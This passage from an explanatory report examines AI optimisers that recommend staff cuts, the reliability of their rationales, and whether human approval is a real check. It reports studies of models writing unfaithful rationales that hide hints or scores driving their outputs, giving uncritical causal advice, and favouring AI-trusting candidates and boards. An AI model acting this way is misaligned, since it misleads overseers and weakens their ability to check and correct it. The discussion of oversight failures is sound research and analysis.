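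Human judgement was hardly more consistent. Fifteen civil service specialists in AI tools scored 71 tasks on the same scale, and their agreement was 0.361 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet the average of the eight models correlated at 0.894 with the average of the fifteen people. Both results can hold because averaging cancels out individual quirks, such as one reviewer's habit of scoring everything low. When Ledingham and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two groups, the models' average matched one group almost as closely as the other group did, at 0.87 compared with 0.89.

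The averaged score is a decent summary of expert opinion, and probably better than the score of any one expert or model. But it is still opinion, because neither the reviewers nor the models had watched an AI system attempt the 71 tasks. Averaging can also hide what a disagreement is about. The table shows three tasks on which the eight models split.

| Task | Lowest score and reason | Highest score and reason | Average |
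|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopying and scanning | 0.0: a person has to operate the machine | 1.0: existing technology can automate routine copying | 0.44 |
| Reading aloud to a visually impaired judge | 0.0: the judge needs a human reader's tone and pace | 1.0: software can turn text into speech quickly and accurately | 0.44 |
| Recording votes in Parliament | 0.0: somebody must be there in person | 0.9: AI can record votes from official feeds | 0.35 |

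In these cases the reasons are more useful than the average. Nobody can usefully argue with 0.44, but the person who does the photocopying can check a reason by saying whether the documents arrive on paper. A plausible reason is still not enough to justify a score, since every score in the table has one, from one end of the scale to the other.

### Can the model supply the reason?

A written rationale can be wrong about the work, which the person doing the work can often point out. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the output. An unfaithful rationale may still contain a sound argument for the cut, but it misstates what would have changed the result, so the analyst who disproves the 26-hour figure may find that the recommendation stays the same.

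In one of the pilot tests by Ledingham and colleagues, exposure scores affected a model's choices even though it had been explicitly told not to react to them. The model redesigned 100 roles by swapping some of their tasks for new ones. When it could see the scores, the new tasks scored on average 0.161 lower than the ones they replaced. When it could not see them, the difference was only 0.088. A rationale that mentioned only productivity would have concealed the scores' influence.

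Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and a quiz is very different from a staffing plan, so the percentages may not apply to current products. But a company could use the same method by adding an irrelevant detail to a team's records, such as a postholder's age, and checking whether the recommended cut changes without the rationale mentioning it.

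*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. The researchers paired 800 agents, all running on the same Llama model, in a game where they made repeated risky choices together and divided the credit or blame after each round. How far an agent favoured itself in these ratings had almost no relation to how much weight it gave its partner's outcomes when choosing, once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. They advise against relying on such self-reports for oversight. But they tested only one model, and numerical ratings of responsibility differ from written reasons for a decision.

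A model may also report its reasoning faithfully when that reasoning is poor. Advice about cuts often depends on a causal claim, for instance that adopting AI will lower a company's labour costs because costs are lower at companies that have adopted it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four language models would point out the weakness in such claims. Each of its six scenarios presented a correlation that did not justify a causal conclusion. In the workforce reduction scenario, firms that used AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, but they may also have differed from other firms in size or industry.

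The models received each scenario in two forms. An academic version asked them to examine the data in terms of causal relationships, and a practical version asked for management advice, usually for a proposal or a presentation. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the correlation or the possibility that cause and effect ran the other way. General advice to "consider carefully" did not count.

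For each model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the practical ones. In the five scenarios that called for a recommendation or a way to present one, only one of the 200 practical answers was cautious, and none of the 40 in the workforce scenario were. In the remaining scenario, where the question was "How should we judge this?", 34 of the 40 practical answers were cautious.

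The comparison is somewhat lopsided because only the academic version mentioned causal relationships. Part of the gap may arise because models address what they are asked to address. The scoring also relied on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models under test, although Okumura independently scored 50 of its answers and agreed in 90% of cases. The lopsidedness is part of the problem for managers, because somebody preparing for a board meeting is more likely to ask how to present a 15% saving than whether the comparison supports it.

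In a second experiment, Okumura added one simple request after the practical answers: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The number of cautious answers rose from 33 to 219 out of 240, so the models could evidently produce the relevant objections. An organisation can build such a request into its procedure or, as Okumura suggests, have a separate AI system audit the proposals. But even if a model raises the right doubt about firm size, the manager can't learn from it what the clerk's phone calls were for if nobody has written that down.

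### The Houston teachers

A written rationale at least gives people something to dispute. Teachers in Houston, Texas, instead had scores, which their school district bought from the software company SAS. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and low ones counted towards dismissal. SAS treated the calculation as a trade secret, and the district did not have it either, so neither the teachers nor the district could check whether a score was correct.

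The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He reasoned that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected a separate argument that the scores were too crude for the district to use at all. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

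The Houston system scored individual workers and did not redesign their work, and the teachers' claim relied on protections for public employees that private companies do not owe their staff. But a clerk who received an exposure score from a supplier's secret formula would also be unable to learn how it was computed. The judge did not need to find that any particular score was wrong, because the teachers' complaint was that they could not find out whether their scores were right.

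### When accuracy is enough

Some people would say that an explanation is too much to ask for. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and patients were right to take it. If an optimiser's cuts reliably turn out well, an organisation might do better to follow it than to wait for a reason, especially since managers also invent reasons after the fact. A persuasive explanation can even do harm by leading people to accept a bad proposal they would otherwise have questioned.

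This argument is good when the organisation can soon measure the outcome it cares about and makes the same kind of decision many times. For example, software might decide how many clerks should answer the phones each morning. By evening, the manager knows how long callers waited, and after a few months she can compare the software's record with that of the person who used to draw up the rota. If the software does better and callers get the help they need, she loses little by not knowing how it weighs Mondays against bank holidays. She can also reverse a bad decision the next day.

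Removing a post is different in most of these respects. The 12% figure is accurate only for the wage bill. A track record would need to include costs and missed urgent referrals, some of which would take months to discover. Cuts also vary more than morning rotas do. Ledingham and colleagues say that checking a few teams' redesigns would show only that they made sense for those teams, because each team has its own mix of tasks. Aspirin, by contrast, had a long record of use by people with much the same complaint.

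A manager who knows that an optimiser is right 95% of the time still cannot tell which of its cuts are mistakes. Suppose it removes 80 posts, four of them by mistake. If rehiring and retraining cost £60,000 per mistake, the four mistakes cost £240,000. Giving all 80 postholders a reason and hearing their replies might take £500 of staff time each, or £40,000 in total, which would pay for itself by preventing one mistake. If each mistake cost only £5,000 to reverse, all four would cost £20,000, and the organisation would save money by making the cuts and correcting the mistakes afterwards. This calculation leaves out the harm to the people who lost their jobs by mistake, and it assumes that the organisation would notice the mistakes.

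## When human approval is a real decision

Hearing the clerk's objection helps her only if somebody can act on it. In most organisations that would be the manager who signs off the cut, and this sign-off is the safeguard that Arist's chief executive promised. But the signature looks the same whether the manager made a real decision or approved the cut in name only.

Suppose a director approves all 80 cuts from the earlier example, four of them mistaken, in a two-hour meeting. She has spent an average of 90 seconds on each post and is right 76 times out of 80, the same record she would have if she had signed without reading. Evidence that an organisation's managers usually agree with the software, or even that they are usually right, therefore doesn't show that they are reviewing its proposals.

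### What the reviewer needs

In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing the work each checking duty takes with what the person responsible can actually do, given their records, background knowledge, time and authority. A shortage of any one of these is a problem if it stops the reviewer from finding or correcting an error. They developed this theory from 64 public Reddit threads, mostly about nursing, and did not observe anyone using AI, so it still needs testing. It applies easily to staffing decisions, with one addition about penalties.

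The outpatient manager needs to see the reasons for the cut, including which duties the system attributes to the post and where each would go. She also needs to be able to talk to the clerk, because the phone calls to family doctors are not in the file.

If each conversation with a postholder takes half an hour, reviewing 80 cuts takes 40 hours, or a full working week, so it can't be done in a single meeting.

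She also needs to know the work well enough to notice what is missing. Someone who used to handle referrals might ask who will ring the doctor about an unclear letter, but a finance director probably wouldn't think of it.

The reviewer must have the authority to refuse, delay or change the proposal. Atiku and colleagues do not require every reviewer to have the final say, and they count it as shared oversight if a reviewer can take the problem to someone who will deal with it.

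Finally, she must be able to refuse without creating a problem for herself. If the hospital has already counted the £48,000 saving in next year's budget, she has to find the money somewhere else to keep the post. If she approves a bad cut, she may never hear about the delayed referrals, because they will turn up months later in another department. These incentives may lead even a well-informed manager with full authority to approve a bad cut.

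Improving one condition does little for the others. Better explanations are little use to a director with 90 seconds per post, and Atiku and colleagues say much the same about source links and other forms of transparency. Time is especially vulnerable because an organisation may use up the hours that AI is supposed to save before anyone knows how much checking remains. Atiku and colleagues recommend measuring this work, which was substantial in the redesigned civil service teams, and protecting time for it before counting any savings.

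### Automation bias

A reviewer who has all of this may still accept the software's output because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each image had a suggested category beside it, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

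The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but even these specialists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong while looking at an image that contained the evidence they needed. A manager approving a cut usually has less to go on, because the evidence against it may not be on her screen. But she can phone a colleague, which the radiologists could not do.

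An experiment on hiring is closer to staffing decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured applicants of one race. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

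The candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice that followed the system was an obvious mistake. The bias appeared only across many choices. The same could happen with cuts. A manager might find each proposal to remove a junior post reasonable and not notice that the software never proposes removing a senior one, as in the civil service redesigns.

### Uber's reviewers

Uber, the ride-hailing company, closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected what looked like fraud. Uber said that specialists on its risk team in Kraków had examined the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this as human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It considered the review little more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome and nobody had spoken to the drivers beforehand.

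Uber had to show the court what its employees' review could change, not just that they had looked at the files. The same sort of question matters for a workflow optimiser, although the case concerned individual drivers rather than the design of a workflow and depended on data protection law, which has special rules for decisions made solely by automated means.

### A dismissal at Andon Market

In a stranger case, people influenced the software's recommendation before they approved it. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In August 2026 the startup announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, which it believed to be a first for an AI boss. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributed the decision to Claude, the Anthropic model on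 which Luna runs.

Luna had written a staff handbook before the employee started. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the handbook allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and reduced hours or dismissal for further lateness. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and according to Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l’agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026), the agent formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

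Someone at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look for the handbook. The agent then recommended a documented verbal warning and said that dismissal was premature because no earlier formal step was on file. The staff member replied that they had already had several conversations about lateness offline, complained that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply, and still offered the alternative of a final written warning with two weeks to improve. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted to Time that the staff member had asked "a leading question", as The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports.

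People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Petersson said they would have stepped in if it had been illegal or unethical, but they thought the dismissal was warranted. Their approval was a real decision by the standards above, because they had the logs, months of experience with the employee and, since Andon Labs was the legal employer, full authority to say no.

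They didn't have an independent recommendation. A manager who rejects the first advice she gets and hints at the answer she wants learns little when she gets it. Left to itself, Luna was lenient. When an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late in July, the agent logged "no issue". In a statement quoted by Pirate Wires, Andon Labs says that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

Andon Labs also replayed the decision on seven top models and says most would have done the same. If the replays included the leading question, they mainly show that other models respond to it the same way. They also can't show whether the employee had been properly warned. Luna found no formal warning on file and relied on the staff member's word, but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says Luna had been issuing warnings for months.

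The dismissal may still have been fair. Seventeen late arrivals are a reason anyone can check, and a better one than a lower cost per case. Luna was judging a worker, and the shop's workflow didn't change, but the same thing could easily happen with a redesign. A manager who wants to close a post could keep rephrasing her request until the optimiser proposes it, then tell the clerk that the software had identified the post as redundant. The clerk would need to see the manager's requests as well as the final recommendation to judge how far that was true.

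### How often nobody decides

A survey suggests that some managers skip human approval. In July 2026, ResumeTemplates, a résumé company, questioned 1,000 managers at US companies with more than 500 employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* reports that 59% use AI in layoff decisions and that 43% "of those managers" had let an AI system finalise a layoff without human review. If that is right, many large companies have already fully automated some job cuts.

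The 43% figure is uncertain because the article gives it first as a share of the managers who use AI for layoff decisions, and later as a share of all the managers surveyed. On the first reading, about 254 of the 1,000 managers had let AI finalise a layoff. On the second, 430 had, which is nearly three quarters of the 590 who use AI for these decisions at all. The smaller number seems more plausible, because only 24% said they used AI for such decisions often or all the time.

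Even 254 would be a lot, but the figure depends on what the managers meant. The survey recorded what they said they had done, and nobody checked their answers against company records. A manager who asked a chatbot to rank her team and then passed the names to the personnel department might say that AI had finalised the decision, though somebody else could still have stopped it. ResumeTemplates also gains publicity from an alarming result. The survey is decent evidence that managers at large companies consult AI about layoffs, but poor evidence of how often software makes the final decision.

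In the same survey, 58% of managers could not confirm that anyone had tested their tool for bias, and 38% said they had received no training on its ethical use. People have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance, so these answers may be more reliable than the survey's more dramatic ones. A manager who doesn't know whether a tool has been tested is poorly equipped to decide when to overrule it.

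### Who becomes a reviewer

Over time, the quality of review also depends on whom an organisation hires and promotes. If software also helps make those decisions, it may screen out the people most inclined to check its work. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in two simulations in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*.

For the hiring simulation, a language model rewrote the personal introduction in each of 566 real résumés, leaving the qualifications alone. One version expressed strong trust in AI. In a sceptical version, the candidate knew AI well but stressed verification and human authority over decisions. A neutral version mentioned using AI without much comment, and a fourth did not mention it. Seven language models then chose between pairs of versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders.

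All seven models preferred the trusting candidate to the sceptical one. Mao and colleagues measured the trusting candidate's lead as its share of wins minus its share of losses, which ranged from 42 points for Claude 3 Haiku to 81 for GPT-4o. With no ties, an 81-point lead means winning about nine times in ten. The models also preferred candidates who never mentioned AI over sceptical ones, though sometimes only slightly.

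The models did not reliably reward enthusiasm, however. Two of the seven favoured the neutral candidate over the trusting one, Gemini 3 Flash by 34 points. Only the penalty for caution was consistent. It was also limited, since real qualifications still mattered when the models compared different people, so a well-qualified sceptic would not necessarily lose to a weak enthusiast.

In the second simulation, company boards voted on 154 invented business proposals. Some were sound, while others were persuasive but contained one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that did not add up. Each board was made up of copies of GPT-4o instructed to hold the same attitude to AI, and every board received the same AI-written analysis of each proposal. The table shows the share of proposals that the boards approved.

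| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 11.0 points |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 23.0 points |
| Not mentioned | 97.5% | 51.4% | 46.1 points |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 82.6 points |

The sceptical boards rejected most of the bad proposals without turning down more of the good ones than the trusting boards did. But their approval rate fell by 9 points when Mao and colleagues labelled the same proposals as AI-generated instead of human-written. Trusting boards ignored the label, but they were 16 points more likely to approve a plan that handed executive decisions to AI than an ordinary operational plan. If real boards behaved like this, hiring trusting managers could lead to more delegation to AI and give people fewer chances to object.

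That is a big assumption, because the boards contained no people. The sceptics' instructions emphasised verification, so it is not surprising that they verified more. A real manager can distrust AI and still be careless, and few boards have members who all agree. The flaws could also all be found by reading the proposals. If a proposal to cut the outpatient post omitted the phone calls to family doctors, a sceptical board reading only the proposal could miss them as easily as a trusting one.

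### Is a bad check worse than none?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human approval can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, partly because of automation bias. He also argues that the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the presence of a human reassures people, and that they let the agency and the software company blame that person for not catching the error.

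For the hospital, this would mean buying an optimiser too unreliable to run alone, on the promise that a manager will check its proposals. She then has 90 seconds for each. If urgent referrals go astray, the supplier can point out that its software only made a recommendation, and the hospital can point to her signature.

The strength of this objection depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. If it would let the software cut posts by itself, even a hurried manager may stop the worst mistakes. If it would have asked the clerks or bought nothing, requiring the manager's signature has done harm. Green's first objection is also about how people perform, which varies. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Atiku and colleagues likewise treat good oversight as something organisations can arrange by giving a particular reviewer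 enough time, information and authority for a particular task.

Green disagrees with that less than he may seem to. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and put both to public review. He and the defenders of oversight can therefore agree that oversight needs testing, but they differ over what to assume in the meantime. Green would have the agency wait for the evidence before using the system.

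A company could run such a test fairly cheaply by adding ten proposals with known flaws to a manager's normal queue. The proposals would involve invented teams, so that no real clerk is told her job is being cut. The manager's score would be the share of sound proposals she approves minus the share of flawed ones she approves, the same gap that Mao and colleagues calculated for their boards. The director who signed all 80 cuts would score zero despite being right 95% of the time, and so would someone who refused everything. Ten flawed proposals are enough to be informative, because a reviewer who usually misses half of such flaws has only about a 1% chance of catching nine or more.

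The test would have to take place under ordinary conditions, with the usual deadlines and savings targets, because a manager who knows she is being watched may find time she doesn't normally have. It would also cover only the kinds of flaw somebody thought to include, so a company that filled its test with arithmetic errors wouldn't learn whether its managers notice missing phone calls. The company would do better to base some of the proposals on past cuts it later regretted, including at least one where the reason for regret wasn't in the file and the manager could have found it only by asking the person who did the job.

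## Removing steps and staff in clinical care

Changing how a hospital handles scheduling, referrals and discharges can change a patient's treatment, even though hospitals class much of this work as administration. These tasks determine how soon a patient sees somebody and what that person knows by then. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the software company Imprivata, gives the example of a patient with a newly swollen leg whose doctor orders an ultrasound. An AI agent books it for the following week, which nominally completes the task. If the swelling comes from a blood clot, the clot may travel to the lungs before the appointment.

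Repeat prescriptions carry a similar risk. Most requests are routine, but one may be for a drug that is unsafe to continue without a recent kidney check. Kelly's company sells software that controls access to hospital systems, so he has an interest in recommending tight access controls for AI agents, but his example doesn't depend on that interest. A hurried clerk could book the same slot, but could also notice the word "swelling" and ask a nurse.

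### A shorter discharge

In an invented example, Mr Hall is 76 and has taken warfarin, a blood thinner, for years. During a hospital stay, his doctors switch him to apixaban, a newer blood thinner. On the day he leaves, a doctor writes a summary and the pharmacy makes up his tablets. A nurse then spends 20 minutes going through them with him and his daughter. The hospital's workflow optimiser finds that patients often wait until late afternoon for this conversation because the nurses are busy. It replaces the conversation with a printed sheet, and patients go home three hours earlier on average.

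Mr Hall's discharge sheet has an instruction to take apixaban and, further down, one to stop taking warfarin. He has half a box of warfarin at home and takes both drugs. The nurse would have asked what medicines he had at home. Nine days later he goes to a different hospital, near his daughter's house, with internal bleeding. The first hospital's event log includes a discharge that finished three hours early but nothing about the bleeding.

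Some evidence supports the links in this account. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, found that poor counselling of patients and moves between care settings were each associated with higher odds that an error caused harm. Patients and families helped to detect about one error in ten, which they can do only if someone has told them what to expect. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) found that patients had 12% higher odds of an unplanned return within seven days if their ward had been short of nurses during the day. They note that nurses do most discharge planning on the day shift.

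The hospital would struggle to find the harm in its own figures. With 3,000 discharges a year, dropping the conversation saves 1,000 hours of nursing time, worth £30,000 at £30 an hour. If an unplanned readmission costs £3,000, ten extra ones cancel that saving, leaving aside the value of the freed beds. But in the Japanese hospitals that Morioka and colleagues studied, about 11% of patients came back within 30 days. At that rate the hospital would have 330 readmissions in a normal year, and the number would typically vary by about 17 through chance, so ten more would go unnoticed. The hospital's figures would also miss patients who, like Mr Hall, go somewhere else.

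The old workflow may also have kept another patient waiting in the emergency department for those three hours until Mr Hall's bed was free. The nurse could instead talk to Mr Hall in the morning, while the pharmacy makes up the tablets. That would save most of the time and still let the nurse ask about the cupboard, but only somebody who knew the reason for the conversation would insist on keeping it.

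### The second mammogram reader

Breast cancer screening provides the strongest case for removing a clinical step. European guidelines recommend that two readers examine every screening mammogram. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), several countries struggle to sustain this because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could replace much of the second reading of mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those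 that scored 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

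| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

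The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the final results as "fewer missed cancer cases", which slightly overstates the evidence. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, and it may well be better.

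The extra detections are also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without screening. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have made the woman ill. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), believes the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. That's plausible, but small cancers are also the most likely to include harmless cases, and results from later screening rounds would be a better test.

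MASAI also changed two things at once. It removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers marked images. The marks may have helped those readers find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes clinics keeping both radiologists and adding the software. A clinic with plenty of radiologists might find still more cancers that way. MASAI didn't measure how many, because no group in the trial had both the software and two readers for every scan.

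### Why this removal was justified

The MASAI researchers knew the purpose of the step they removed. A second reader is there to catch cancers that the first one misses, so the researchers knew that they had to count missed cancers. Nobody had worked out the purpose of the nurse's conversation with Mr Hall in the same way.

They also had a comparison group, and random assignment made the two groups alike apart from chance. Cancer rates vary with the age of the women and from year to year, so a clinic that switched to AI and compared this year's results with last year's could easily have mistaken that variation for an effect of the software.

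Patient outcomes mattered because the workload figure couldn't show whether the change was safe. The 44% fall in readings resulted largely from the rule for assigning readings, and would have been about the same if the software had given low scores to half the cancers. The outpatient office's 12% saving is similar in this respect.

Finally, the researchers waited for the interval-cancer results, which needed two years of follow-up. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which gave no sign that detection had fallen. The workload results came out in early 2025, but the interval-cancer results did not appear until January 2026. A hospital that planned one year ahead would have had the workload saving long before it knew about the interval cancers.

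Nobody needed to explain why the software gave one woman a score of 4 and another a 10, because the same kind of decision came up more than 50,000 times and the women's later diagnoses showed how well the rule worked. In such cases, a good record can substitute for an explanation of each decision.

That record is for one version of the software, however. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version from MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%, compared with 6.5% for the newer version. The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader. Medical-device rules cover this kind of software but may not cover an optimiser that shortens discharges.

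The trial doesn't show that a hospital needs fewer radiologists. The AI group had about 48,000 fewer readings. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, that is roughly 970 hours of reading, less than one full-time post for a year. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers said radiologists could spend the time on other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waits. A hospital that cut a post instead would need to find out what else that radiologist did.

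### Double-checking medicines

Clinical steps can also survive for decades without good evidence. In many children's hospitals, two nurses must check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of one such hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

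The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and two nurses completed one for 93.5% of those. The checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a completed double-check than without one, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

The observers also saw a likely reason. In a proper double-check, the second nurse works out the answer independently, but this happened for only 36 doses, or 1%. For nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. Both kinds of check would look the same in an event log with two signatures, but Westbrook and colleagues could tell them apart because observers watched the nurses.

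An optimiser would have good grounds to question this step. But the study mostly tested checks that were not independent, and its 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that had the same problem, because most of the research it covered had not established whether the checks were independent. A hospital could drop the compulsory check for low-risk medicines and require independent checks for the most dangerous ones. It would then need to count errors again, since the new arrangement would be untested.

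Voluntary checks had better results than compulsory ones. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for the rest. Perhaps nurses ask for a second opinion when something looks odd, and the colleague then pays attention. More careful nurses may also ask more often, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference. Either way, a voluntary check needs a second nurse, and *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists the lack of one among the main barriers to checking. If a hospital removes a post because of the time saved by dropping useless compulsory checks, it may lose the helpful voluntary checks too.

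### Nurse staffing and deaths

For decades, researchers have studied the effects of having fewer nurses, but they have rarely removed nurses to do so. Much of the older work compared hospitals at a single point in time. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* considers such comparisons of limited use for determining cause and effect. A hospital with few nurses may also have old equipment or poor management. Longitudinal studies follow patients over time and can compare each ward's staffing with its usual level.

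*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) examines 626,313 admissions to four English hospital trusts between 2015 and 2020. Each day in the first five of a patient's stay when registered nurses worked fewer hours per patient than the ward's average was associated with a 7.9% higher risk of death, compared with 3% in an earlier study of 138,133 English patients. Each day with too few nursing assistants was associated with a 7.2% higher risk. For patients whose risk of dying is 5%, a 7.9% increase means a risk of about 5.4%, or roughly four more deaths per 1,000 patients.

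A staffing cut can therefore do harm even if it spares the registered nurses. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* (2024) suggests that when assistants are missing, registered nurses probably take over their work, and some of the care that only registered nurses can give comes late or not at all.

Griffiths and colleagues also estimated that making up a shortage of registered nurses with permanent ones lowered the risk of death by 7.7%, while using temporary ones lowered it by only 4.1%. A hospital that removes nursing posts and later fills them with agency nurses may regain only about half of the benefit it lost.

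Morioka and colleagues found a similar pattern in 77,289 admissions to nine Japanese hospitals. They called a patient's stay understaffed if nursing hours fell below the ward's median for the year. Patients with understaffed stays had 22% higher odds of dying in hospital. When the researchers matched similar patients in pairs, 3.1% of those with understaffed stays died, compared with 2.8% of the others. That is about three more deaths per 1,000 patients, or about 12% higher odds, so matching nearly halved the estimated effect. In the matched groups, patients with understaffed stays received about 28 fewer minutes of nursing per day.

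These studies can't prove that missing nurses caused the deaths. Nursing hours per patient fall when a ward suddenly fills up, and the crowding may harm patients in other ways, such as by delaying tests. Morioka and colleagues note that managers may put more nurses on wards with many novices, which would distort the comparison. Using a ward's own median as the baseline also treats its usual staffing as adequate, even if the ward is always short of nurses. Unplanned shortages also differ from a planned, permanent cut. After such a cut, the hospital can reorganise the work, which may reduce the effect, but patients have fewer nurses every day.

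The evidence is too uncertain for a manager to know which shift could spare a nurse. Morioka and colleagues found no link between deaths and understaffing in the evening and at night. An earlier Swiss study they cite linked evening shortages to more deaths and morning shortages to fewer, but it defined shortages differently.

Randomised trials could settle more of this, but Morioka and colleagues say they are often impractical or unethical for nurse staffing. A manager who wants to remove a nursing post will therefore rarely have evidence as good as MASAI's, though she will have consistent observational studies from several countries suggesting that patients are more likely to die when nurses are scarce. Those studies don't rule out every cut, but they give her reason to ask for evidence on patient outcomes before she accepts a figure for staff hours.

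### What clinicians want to know

Software that organises whole clinical workflows is newer, and research on it consists largely of small tests and studies of what people expect. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and followed a short briefing on what an AI agent is. The researchers grouped the answers into themes.

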